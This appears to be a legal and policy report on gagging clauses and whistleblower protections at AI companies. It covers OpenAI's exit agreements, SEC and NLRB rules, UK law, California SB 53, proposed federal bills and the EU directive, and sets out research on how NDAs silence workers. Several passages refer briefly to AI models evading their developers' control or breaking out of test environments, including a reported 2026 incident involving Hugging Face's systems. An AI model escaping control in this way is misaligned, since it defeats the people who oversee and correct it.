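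OpenAI came closer to complying on timing. California requires employers to give departing employees at least five business days to consult a lawyer. OpenAI allowed seven days, which include five business days unless there is a public holiday. But the period must also be reasonable, and an arbitrator could have found seven days too short for a 25-paragraph document on which millions of dollars depended.

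### Federal protection for talk about working conditions

Federal labour law gives non-supervisory employees the right to discuss their pay and working conditions and to act together to improve them, even without a union, as the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) explains. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces this right.

In 2020 McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital, permanently laid off eleven workers. It offered them severance if they promised to keep the terms secret and never to make statements that could harm its image. In February 2023 the NLRB ruled that an employer breaks the law merely by offering an agreement worded this broadly. In *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb* (2024), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the order against the hospital on the narrower ground that it had bypassed the workers' union. The court did not decide whether the wording alone would have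 been enough.

The ruling has two large gaps for AI companies. It does not protect supervisors, so it would not have helped the heads of OpenAI's safety teams, who may have known the most. It also covers only statements about working conditions, which would include a researcher's complaint that her team had to work every weekend before a launch, but probably not her warning that the model could help someone build a weapon.

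OpenAI's release preserved rights under federal labour law, but it also listed that law among those under which the employee waived her claims. The NLRB might well have found this confusing enough to discourage employees from using their rights.

McLaren Macomb may not last much longer:

- In February 2025 the NLRB's acting general counsel withdrew his predecessor's guidance on the decision. Such guidance does not bind the board, as Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026) points out, and a judge relied on the decision as recently as May 2026.
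- In April 2026 the board applied it against a company called Prime Communications, but two members added that they would be open to reconsidering it, according to the NLRB (2026).
- On 17 August a third Republican joined the board. By custom, it takes three votes to overturn a precedent, as Brightmine (2026) explains.
- Nine days later the general counsel asked the board to overrule the decision, according to the law firm Benesch (2026).

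The first precedent that the NLRB's new majority reversed concerned a different question, the discipline of workers who lose their tempers during pickets and similar protests (Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*). McLaren Macomb therefore seems to remain in effect for now.

OpenAI's terms might have failed even under the older, more lenient test. Before the board's ruling, a judge had applied that test and found the hospital's agreements lawful, partly because they were voluntary and "did not impact" workers' "previously accrued benefits". OpenAI's terms threatened vested equity, which is a previously accrued benefit.

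### Trade secrets given to officials and lawyers

Sometimes an employee can't report a suspected crime without revealing how a system works. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a 2016 federal law, lets her disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if she does so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The company then can't hold her liable under federal or state trade secret law. She doesn't have this immunity if she gives the secret to a journalist, or if the danger she describes breaks no law.

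Employers must mention this immunity in contracts about confidential information, or refer to a policy that explains it. An employer that doesn't can still sue over a leak, but it can't recover punitive damages or legal fees from the employee under the Act. OpenAI did not mention the immunity in the leaked release, but may have done so in the attached confidentiality agreement. The law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto listed the Act among the laws that OpenAI's agreements may have violated, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024).

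### The complaint to the securities regulator

The same firm represented one or more anonymous whistleblowers who complained to the SEC about OpenAI. Their complaint relied on Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the SEC. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over its separation agreements. An employee who thinks her company has misled investors about its safety testing could use this protection, but she may have nothing to report to the SEC if the company has been honest about a dangerous product.

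The whistleblowers' lawyers wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July 2024, urging him to enforce the rule "swiftly and aggressively", in the paraphrase of ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The Washington Post obtained the letter from a source in Congress and reported on it on 13 July. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four alleged violations:

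- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements secret, even though the agreements themselves contained securities violations.
- Employees had to give up the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

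The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure agreement and to fine the company for each improper one. They also wanted OpenAI to tell past and current staff about the violations and about their right to report, and to correct its "culture of secrecy".

The agreements they gave the SEC are not public and may differ from the release that Vox published. Paragraph 5 of that release let the employee give information to "any state or federal agency", which is a fairly good answer to the complaint about a missing exception. The release gives more support to the complaint about consent. Paragraph 12 barred her from disclosing confidential information without written permission from the chief operating officer, and a worried employee might not have realised that the exception in paragraph 5 still applied.

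The allegation about rewards looks strongest. The SEC can pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in a case their information made possible, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's Latest Enforcement Sweep*. In OpenAI's release, departing employees waived "any monetary or other recovery" from claims that an agency pursued on their behalf. OpenAI could argue that this covered only money from OpenAI, not rewards paid by the SEC. But few departing employees would have seen the difference, and the SEC has penalised companies for wording that might discourage a report, even when there was no sign that it had.

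In May 2026, the SEC acted against the shoe retailer Foot Locker, whose separation agreements required people to give up SEC whistleblower rewards. Foot Locker paid a penalty even though it had never enforced the term and had removed it before the SEC's staff contacted the company (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). Removing such terms from its contracts in May 2024 would therefore not have ruled out a penalty for OpenAI.

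The SEC had brought nearly two dozen cases under the rule by October 2023, according to Regulatory and Compliance's *Words Matter* (2023). The penalties vary enormously:

| Company | Year | Penalty | What the SEC objected to |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBR | 2015 | $130,000 | Warning witnesses in internal investigations not to discuss them without permission |
| Monolith Resources | 2023 | $225,000 | Making leavers give up SEC rewards |
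| J.P. Morgan | 2024 | $18 million | Confidentiality agreements with clients |
| GQG Partners | 2024 | $500,000 | Confidentiality terms for staff, job candidates and a former employee |
| Two Sigma | 2025 | $90 million | Separation agreements, together with unrelated failures in its investment models |
| Foot Locker | 2026 | $148,000 | Making leavers give up SEC rewards |

Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto wrote in National Law Review that J.P. Morgan's penalty was the largest at the time under the SEC's whistleblower protection rule. Two Sigma's total was higher, but another National Law Review article reports that the settlement also covered its investment models, so it is a poor guide to penalties for gagging terms. *The SEC is Serious about the Whistleblower Protection Rule. Don't Blow It!* (London, 2024) describes the GQG case, which is closer to OpenAI's because it mainly involved staff contracts.

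Foot Locker paid $1,000 for each of 148 agreements, according to Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026). At that rate, OpenAI would have paid $500,000 for a hypothetical 500 such agreements, less than a third of what Daniel Kokotajlo alone expected to lose by refusing to sign.

The SEC has not announced any action against OpenAI over the complaint. Debevoise describes the Foot Locker case as the first settlement of its kind since January 2025, so the SEC did not reach one with OpenAI in between. The SEC can close a matter without announcing it, and may have done so here.

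The complaint did get attention in Congress. On 1 August 2024 Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who had campaigned against restrictive NDAs for more than a decade, wrote to Sam Altman. Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and requested copies of the new ones. He also asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023, and how often employees had sought its permission to disclose information to federal authorities. The last question was shrewd because employees needed no permission to report to the SEC, so any such requests would have suggested that the contracts had misled them. Grassley set a deadline of 15 August, but OpenAI's answers do not appear to be public.

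### Gagging clauses in the UK

Google DeepMind's London contracts raise different questions because UK law protects some warnings about legal conduct. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 makes a term in an agreement between a worker and an employer void "in so far as" it would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure. It leaves the rest of the term in place. The section applies to contracts people sign when they are hired and to those they sign when they leave.

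To make a protected disclosure, a worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that it tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including crimes, breaches of legal obligations, environmental damage and threats to anyone's health or safety. A threat to safety counts even if it breaks no law and even if the people at risk live abroad.

But the worker has to disclose information, meaning facts and not just an opinion. She may be protected if she reports that a model gave testers working instructions for making a toxin, but she isn't protected if she only says that Google is reckless.

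Whom she tells also matters. The law makes it fairly easy to go to an employer or a designated regulator. If she goes to the press, she must normally show that doing so was reasonable, that she believed the information was substantially true and that she was not acting for personal gain. She must also have already raised the matter with her employer or a regulator, or have had good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The test is looser for exceptionally serious failures.

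Sofia Liguori would have had mixed prospects under these rules. She had raised concerns inside Google before she resigned, and she could argue that military uses of AI endanger lives. But much of what she told reporters was moral criticism of contracts that newspapers had already described, and a court might find too little information in it to protect. Google's clause was therefore probably valid against a good part of what she said. Even so, Google would have had to prove a financial loss to get substantial damages. A judge asked to silence her before a trial would also have had to give weight to freedom of expression under the Human Rights Act 1998.

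The Employment Rights Act 2025 changes little here. It makes clear that a report of sexual harassment can be a protected disclosure, and provides for voiding terms that stop workers from talking about harassment or discrimination. It has no similar rule for criticism of a company's products or customers.

If UK law applied to Nanda's agreement, it may also explain why Anthropic paid for his lawyer. A worker can't give up most statutory employment claims in a settlement with an employer without independent advice, so UK employers commonly pay for that advice.

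### Which speech was protected all along?

The table shows how these rules apply to a former OpenAI employee who signed the release in California in 2024, and to a Google DeepMind researcher with the London clause. It leaves out statutes written for AI workers, which came later.

| What she does | OpenAI, California | Google DeepMind, London |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a suspected breach of the law to the right regulator | Protected | Protected |
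| Tells a newspaper about harassment or other unlawful conduct at work | Probably protected | Protected if going to the press was justified |
| Complains publicly about her team's working conditions | Probably protected, unless she was a supervisor | Mostly unprotected, unless there was a danger or a breach of the law |
| Reveals facts showing that a lawful product endangers people | No clear protection | Protected if she told the right people |
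| Says that the company's leaders are reckless | No clear protection | Unprotected |

If Kokotajlo had signed the release and then told an interviewer that he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, he would not have been accusing anyone of breaking the law or disclosing working conditions. In his defence, he would have had to argue that the release lacked a sentence California requires, or persuade an arbitrator that OpenAI had offered him only equity he already owned in exchange for his silence.

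## Do whistleblower laws protect AI workers who warn of dangers that are legal?

In most of the US, an employee who tells the authorities that her company has broken a law has some protection if the company punishes her. If she warns them about something dangerous that no law forbids, she usually has none. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects someone who reports a minor breach of a safety regulation, but not someone who reports that a lawful AI model could kill people. New York's broader law covers contractors as well as employees and protects warnings about serious dangers to public health or safety, according to LawAI.

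Many of the dangers that worry AI researchers fall into this gap. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a group of experts convened by California's governor, who pointed out that a company could release a model without following its own safety policy and still break no law.

Lawmakers can close the gap by protecting the warnings themselves, or by making more of the dangerous conduct illegal so that ordinary whistleblower law applies. California has done some of each. The main bill in Congress would protect warnings, while the European Union relies mostly on making the conduct illegal.

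### California's catastrophic threshold

*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), which became law in September 2025, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Section 1107.1 bars these companies from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting that the public faces a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this, but doesn't have to be right.

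The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property. The model must also contribute to the harm in one of these ways:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
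- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A model certain to injure 40 people would not meet the law's threshold, but one with a 1% chance of injuring 10,000 might, because the law requires only a "foreseeable and material" risk and doesn't define how likely that is. An employee may have no way to tell whether her concern qualifies. LawAI worries that this uncertainty will discourage people from reporting, and points out that New York's law has no such threshold and can cover serious harm to one person.

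The law excludes some very large dangers. The second item on the list doesn't cover a cyberattack of any scale if a person directs the model to carry it out. The law also excludes the federal government's lawful activity, so an employee alarmed by the military's lawful use of her company's model could not rely on this part of the law.

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which are certain serious events such as a loss of control that injures someone. This could mean only a few people on the safety team, or it could include anyone who works on information security, since the theft of a model can be a critical safety incident. An earlier version of the bill also covered contractors, but legislators removed them in September 2025 to meet opponents' objections.

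SB 53 doesn't mention former employees. This matters less for contracts, because the law forbids a company even to "enter into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. It would have been less clear whether the ban covered OpenAI's old exit papers, since a person could sign them several days after her last day, when she was arguably no longer an employee. A court would probably be reluctant to let a company escape the ban by delaying the paperwork, especially because the legislature asked judges to interpret the law liberally.

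A covered employee is protected if she reports the danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate, but not if she takes it to a newspaper, even when the danger is imminent.

### Making the companies' promises binding

SB 53's other provisions probably do more for AI workers. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Breaking any of these rules is illegal, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation to the authorities, not only those on the safety team.

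Suppose a company's published plan says it will test dangerous models only on computers cut off from the internet, and a manager leaves one of those computers connected. Before 2026, this was a broken promise, and an employee who reported it had little protection. Now it violates state law, and an employee who reports it is protected without having to show that 50 people could be hurt.

This protection is limited because companies write these plans themselves and can weaken them, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. An employee who thinks the plan was always too weak has nothing to report under this route.

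An employee who sues for retaliation has to show that her report contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway. She can recover her legal fees and ask for an early court order to stop the retaliation, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. The state's penalty for retaliation is only $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's transparency rules. Because $10,000 is trivial for a large AI company, any deterrence has to come mainly from lawsuits.

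SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports, with monthly updates on what the company has done about them. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but she needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone honest but careless could therefore use the channel properly and still be unprotected by SB 53 if her identity leaked.

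### The "substantial and specific danger" standard

In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, two other Republicans and three Democrats introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate. According to LawAI, the controversy over OpenAI's exit papers helped persuade lawmakers that the bill was needed. Senator Chris Coons, one of the sponsors, said that technology companies know much more about the risks of their products than regulators and the public do (Senator Coons's office, 2025).

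The bill would protect people who report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of victims.

Congress took the phrase from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees, so judges have some experience applying it. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told the Washington Post that she had too few officers to keep parks and roads around the capital safe. The government fired her. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that whether a danger qualifies depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. The following year, the board that hears such cases ordered the government to reinstate her.

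By that test, a researcher who warns that a particular model will probably escape from next month's experiment has a good case, and a much stronger one than a researcher who warns that AI may one day cause human extinction. Extinction could hardly be more serious, but experts disagree about how likely it is, and nobody can say when or how it would happen. So the bill would not cover warnings about the broadest fears in the right-to-warn letter, though it would cover reports of many of the specific observations that might support those fears.

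The difference between the federal standard and California's threshold could matter in ordinary disputes. In January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her objections were unrelated to the firing and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. If her warnings did play a part, SB 53's protection for warnings about catastrophic risks would be of little use, because its list of those risks doesn't include harm to children from a chatbot. A sufficiently specific danger to children could meet the federal standard.

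The federal AI bill expressly covers former employees, contractors and former contractors. They could report to their managers, a regulator, law enforcement or any member of Congress. The bill takes its standard from the law for government employees but, unlike that law, doesn't protect reports to the press. Chambers had spoken to a newspaper, which the law for government employees generally allows if the information isn't classified or otherwise secret by law.

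No contract could waive the rights the bill creates, and an employer could not force a whistleblower into private arbitration. She would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department reached no decision within 180 days. If she won, she could get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees.

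### Where the federal proposals stand

None of the federal proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The 2025 bill went to the Senate committee responsible for labour matters, and the legislation-tracking site PolicySoup still lists it there on its page *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this was its best chance of reaching a vote. They credit the amendment with extending protection to contractors, although the 2025 bill already did so. Filing an amendment doesn't guarantee a vote. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists scores of amendments to the defence bill, each "ordered to lie on the table", meaning that senators could take it up later. Congress was still working on the bill in early December, according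 to the Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026), and it was unclear whether the final version would include the whistleblower text.

The third proposal is *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a much larger discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, dated 2 June. It includes whistleblower provisions, but Sayidali and colleagues consider the 2025 bill stronger.

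The proposals differ most in their effect on state law. The 2025 bill doesn't mention state law, so SB 53 would probably remain in force alongside it. The Great American AI Act would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, including frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, but would leave general laws in place, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

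California's section 1102.5 is a general law, so it should survive if the federal government suspends SB 53's rules on safety plans and incident reports. But it protects reports of violations, and without those rules California employees would have far fewer violations to report. Whether they ended up better protected would depend on how much protection the federal whistleblower provisions added.

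The 2025 bill protects reports of federal violations, but Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that this leaves out employees who report breaches of state AI laws. The bill would protect an OpenAI employee who told Congress that the company had ignored its SB 53 safety plan only if she could also point to a substantial and specific danger.

### Europe's approach

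The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive requires member countries to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025.

The EU's whistleblower directive doesn't protect warnings about dangers that are entirely legal, but the AI Act makes more dangerous conduct illegal. Companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the code of practice that accompanies the Act lists loss of control among them. A company that ignored good evidence that its model might escape could therefore be breaking the law before anyone was hurt. The directive covers potential breaches as well as actual ones, and conduct that defeats the purpose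 of a rule without strictly violating it.

The AI Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, so a company could argue that the Act doesn't cover an unreleased model. A whistleblower could partly answer this argument, because she needs only reasonable grounds to believe that her report was true and fell within the directive.

The directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders, unpaid trainees, job applicants and former staff, a much wider group than either American text covers. It also protects relatives and colleagues who might suffer retaliation. LawAI thinks SB 53 should have covered family members too, since couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI.

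Under the EU whistleblower directive, a whistleblower can go straight to a regulator. She can also go to the press in the situations that OpenAI's EU appendix lists, such as an imminent danger or a regulator's failure to act within three months, or six in justified cases. No contract can remove these rights. She isn't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The directive also counts financial loss as a form of retaliation.

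These protections work through the national laws of EU countries, so they mainly help people employed there. A researcher in San Francisco could report to the AI Office, but she might struggle to use French or Irish law against her American employer.

### A researcher who tells a regulator, then a newspaper

Suppose a safety researcher leaves a large AI company with $2 million in vested equity and a lifelong non-disparagement clause. She believes that an unreleased model is likely to break out of its test environment and reach other organisations' computers. She told her managers before leaving, and they did nothing. She now tells a regulator. After four months with no sign of action, she tells a newspaper.

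The table shows whether each law would stop the company from punishing her, assuming she worked in California for the American laws and in France for the European one.

| Law | Enforcing the clause over her report to the regulator | Cancelling her equity over that report | Doing either over the newspaper interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Unlawful if she counts as a covered employee and the danger is large enough, or if the company broke SB 53 | The same | Not forbidden by SB 53 |
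| AI Whistleblower Protection Act and defence amendment (not law) | Unlawful | Probably unlawful, but the text doesn't mention equity | Not forbidden |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Probably unlawful | Unclear | Unclear |
| EU directive (in force) | Unlawful if she reasonably suspected a breach of the AI Act | The same | Unlawful if the regulator failed to act in time or the danger was imminent |

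SB 53's list of dangers includes a model evading its developer's control, which covers a model that breaks out. But to be protected for reporting a breakout, a worker must also have reason to think that it could seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. When OpenAI's model reached Hugging Face's systems in 2026, nobody reported harm on that scale. Her safest course would be to check whether the company has broken a promise in its published safety plan and, if so, report that instead.

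The federal bill would protect her better because it covers former employees, and her managers' inaction is the "failure to appropriately respond" that it requires. If she had gone to the regulator without telling her managers, the company could have said that it never had the chance to respond.

The whistleblower law would not help the worker, but the company could still lose. She could argue that the clause lacked consideration or broke California's rules on exit agreements, and an OpenAI employee could also point to the company's promise never to cancel vested units.

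The interview could also weaken her protection for the earlier report. Under SB 53 and the federal bill, a company can defend itself by proving that it would have done the same thing for a legitimate reason even without the report. If it cancels her equity the week after the interview, it can say it was responding to the interview, not the report. She might be better off waiting to speak to the press until any dispute over the report is settled, which could take years.

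None of these laws protects a worker who says only that the company is reckless, because that discloses no information about a danger or a breach.

### What the federal bills leave out

Sayidali and colleagues support the federal bills but identify three gaps. One co-author, Karl Koch, founded AIWI, so they are not neutral, but the text of the 2025 bill mostly supports their criticisms.

They argue first that the bills help only people who have already spoken. An employer could still give every departing employee a contract that appeared to ban reports to the government. The contract would be unenforceable against a whistleblower, but an employee deciding whether to report might not know that. They propose copying the securities regulator's Rule 21F-17, which lets the regulator punish a company for the contract itself. SB 53 already does something similar for covered employees, so in this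 respect California's law is stronger than the federal bill.

The second gap is that the bills protect only people whom a company pays, which leaves out independent researchers. AI companies rely on these researchers to test their models, and can cut off their access or sue them if they find something inconvenient. Gitau and colleagues add that evaluators under contract may be left out too. This may be because the 2025 bill defines an "employer" as whoever pays a person to work for them. If OpenAI hired a testing firm, a tester on that firm's staff would be protected from the firm but apparently not from OpenAI.

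The American laws also don't list outside evaluators among the people an employee may tell. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) describes a case where this could matter. One of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired that autumn had been a point of contact for an evaluator investigating the Hugging Face incident. Another says he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI disputes the researchers' account, but even if they are right, telling an evaluator about a danger is not a protected disclosure under SB 53 or the 2025 bill.

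The third gap is equity. The 2025 bill bans discrimination in the terms of "employment or post-employment", which a court could well read as covering a clawback. But its remedies were designed around lost wages. Suppose a researcher earns $400,000 a year and spends six months out of work. Doubling her lost pay would give her $400,000. To recover $2 million in cancelled units, she would have to persuade a judge to treat them as a separate loss and accept a value for shares in a private company. Compensation for exclusion from a tender offer would be harder still to win, because she would keep the units and lose only a chance to sell them. Sayidali and colleagues propose adding a sentence that names equity clawbacks as retaliation. It would be wise to name exclusion from share sales as well, since OpenAI threatened one man with it after he resisted the threat of a clawback.

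### The objection that the laws are too broad

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, CCIA and TechNet, objected to SB 53's whistleblower provisions in 2025. They argued that existing law was adequate and that a special rule for one industry would cause confusion. They also wanted a clear standard, writing that people in research may disagree about what counts as a risk and that "specific and substantial danger" is "inherently subjective".

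The groups' claim about existing law is weak. They said that the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, but the Act's whistleblower provision covers fraud and securities violations. They also cited a California law on unsafe working conditions, which helps employees worried about their own workplace more than those worried about the public. They acknowledged that the state's general protections are "intentionally tied to actions that are illegal". SB 53 was meant to narrow the resulting gap for workers who warn of legal dangers.

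The critics have a better point about subjectivity. Safety researchers disagree sharply about which models are dangerous, and an employee who is wrong can still have reasonable cause for her belief. Once she has filed a report, her employer must meet a high standard of proof to defend firing her, even if she is bad at her job. Someone who expected to be fired could file a report partly to protect herself.

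A mistaken report under SB 53 or the federal bill, however, goes to a manager or an official, not to the public. Under SB 53, these reports are exempt from California's public records law, and officials must consider trade secrets before passing the reports on. OnLabor, a blog on labour law, argues that the federal bill also safeguards employers' legitimate interests, while protecting more people and more kinds of disclosure than California does. A false alarm would usually just take some time to investigate, and would occasionally leave the company with an employee it finds hard to dismiss.

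SB 53's narrower standard isn't necessarily clearer than the federal one. SB 53 sets a numerical threshold of 50 people, but to apply it, an employee has to predict the casualties of an event that has never happened. The federal standard is worded more vaguely, but courts have interpreted that wording for decades, so a researcher's lawyer could probably give her a more confident answer about it.

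## Do the contracts keep people quiet, and what does so once they are gone?

Nobody has measured how much criticism of AI companies these contracts have prevented. Economists have estimated this for ordinary employers, using laws that took effect in California, New Jersey and Illinois in 2019 and 2020.

### What workers wrote after three states limited NDAs

The California law stopped employers from using contracts to hide unlawful conduct at work. The other two laws were narrower, and New Jersey's covered only discrimination, retaliation and harassment. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, studied how the laws changed reviews on Glassdoor, where workers anonymously rate their employers from one to five stars. They analyzed more than 3.6 million reviews written between January 2015 and June 2021. They used "NDA" to include non-disparagement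 agreements.

If NDAs had been keeping people quiet, limiting them should have mattered most in industries where they were common. In a survey of 33,000 workers, 70% of those in professional, scientific and technical services said they had an NDA, compared with 41% in construction. The economists measured how much more the reviews changed in industries with many NDAs than in those with few, then subtracted the same difference in states that had not limited NDAs. A before-and-after comparison would have been misleading, because the states that limited NDAs were also passing other laws against harassment that may have improved workplaces.

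In an industry with typical NDA use, the average rating fell by about 0.16 stars, or 5%. Reviewers wrote 8% more about their employers' drawbacks but no more about the good points. Mentions of harassment or bullying rose by 22%, and reviewers became 20% less likely to hide details about themselves, such as their job title. The economists published a revised version in 2026 with slightly larger effects. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) puts the fall in ratings at 6% and the rise in mentions of harassment at 24%.

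The 22% rise amounts to roughly four extra reviews in every thousand, because only about 1.9% of reviews mentioned harassment. Most workers had no harassment to report or still kept quiet about it. A job seeker would probably want to read those four extra reviews more than most of the others.

The contracts may not explain the whole change. All three laws also protected workers from retaliation for speaking out. News coverage of NDAs peaked around the time the laws passed, and Sockin and colleagues attribute 20–30% of the effects on ratings and hidden identities to that coverage. They also found that ratings fell temporarily after the Harvey Weinstein scandal, more than a year before any of the laws took effect. So publicity alone can make people more willing to speak. At OpenAI, the clause became widely known in the same week that the company dropped it.

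The effect could be larger among AI researchers. Glassdoor reviewers are anonymous, and the more than 100 employers that have sued the site to identify a reviewer have mostly failed. An AI researcher usually has to give her name if she wants people to believe her warning, and she may also have millions of dollars to lose.

On the other hand, she can afford a lawyer and find another job more easily than most workers. The state laws also concerned unlawful conduct at work, while much criticism of AI companies is about legal products and decisions. The 22% figure therefore does not apply directly to OpenAI.

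### Obeying terms that no court would enforce

A former employee might stay silent even if her promise has no legal force. Most research on the effects of unenforceable promises concerns noncompete agreements, in which a worker promises not to join a rival. Some states, including California, generally refuse to enforce them. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used data on 11,500 people in the US labour force. Workers with noncompetes changed jobs less often, and those who moved were more likely to avoid competitors, whether or not their state enforced the agreements.

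Employers that use noncompetes may differ from others in ways that also make people stay, so this correlation is weak evidence by itself. But Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, found that workers tend to think their noncompetes are enforceable even when they are not. According to Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review recent work, about 70% of workers in states that don't enforce noncompetes believed theirs were enforceable, compared with about 75% in states that do.

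Prescott and Starr then told workers whether their own noncompetes were enforceable. The information affected their beliefs and what they said they would do, but an unenforceable noncompete still appeared to influence whether they would take a new job. They may have worried that even a hopeless lawsuit would cost them money, or disliked breaking a promise.

The strongest evidence that a clause changes behaviour comes from an experiment with two finance firms. In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026) randomly varied whether the contracts in about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters included a noncompete. Removing it increased moves between competing employers by 36–52%, which means the clause had been preventing roughly a quarter to a third of the moves that would otherwise have happened. Every contract also contained an NDA, and the researchers found no evidence that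 removing the noncompete caused secrets to leak.

A non-disparagement clause may be easier to obey than a noncompete. Someone who obeys a noncompete may give up a better-paid job, but a former employee who keeps quiet usually loses no money. If people comply when it costs them money, they will probably also comply when the harm falls on the public instead.

OpenAI's researchers were better placed than freelance recruiters to learn that a clause was weak, but knowing this would have helped them less than it helps a worker with a void noncompete. That worker can take the new job and wait to see whether her old employer sues. OpenAI could have cancelled a critic's units or kept her out of a share sale without going to court. The critic would then have had to sue OpenAI, after losing the money she needed to pay for the lawsuit.

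### The count of former OpenAI staff

Shortly after OpenAI released its former staff from their non-disparagement terms, a group on LessWrong tried to find out who was free to speak. Their post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, asked former employees to say publicly if they were free of the terms, so that everyone else's silence would become more noticeable. The title refers to the "warrant canary", a statement on some internet companies' websites that they have never received a secret government demand for customer data. If a demand arrives, the company deletes the statement, which alerts readers without breaking the order to keep quiet.

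The group estimated that more than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's exit agreement. Only five had publicly said the company had released them. A handful of others said the terms had never applied to them.

The group feared that many of the rest were still under the agreement, including people who had gone on to evaluate or regulate AI. But Piper, who was confident that the release was real, commented that the overwhelming majority of people who received OpenAI's email had made no immediate public statement about it. So the count is a poor measure of how many people were free. The recipients' silence does show that former employees may say nothing even when they are free to speak and are asked only to confirm it.

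Jacob Hilton offered several reasons why former employees stayed quiet after being released from their agreements. Some still feared retaliation or were unsure of their legal position, while others were taking time to decide what to say. He thought most did not want to attach their names to a controversy and were not inclined to criticise a former employer. Those with no complaint might not see a reason to announce their release.

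### Who spoke after the release?

OpenAI's former staff became more vocal after May 2024. Seven signed the right-to-warn letter in June, two of them anonymously, and twelve offered to help the court in Elon Musk's case the following April. Together that is at most 19 people, or less than 4% of 500. This count leaves out people who criticised the company on their own, and some of those included may never have signed the exit agreement.

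Few of the best-known critics spoke because OpenAI had released them:

| Critic | When they spoke | Had the clause been stopping them? |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | 17 May 2024, before the release | Evidently not; he may not have signed yet |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | From spring 2024 | No, he refused to sign |
| Jacob Hilton | From about the time of the release | Possibly; he had signed and was then released |
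| Todor Markov | April 2025 | No, he was still at OpenAI when it dropped the clause |

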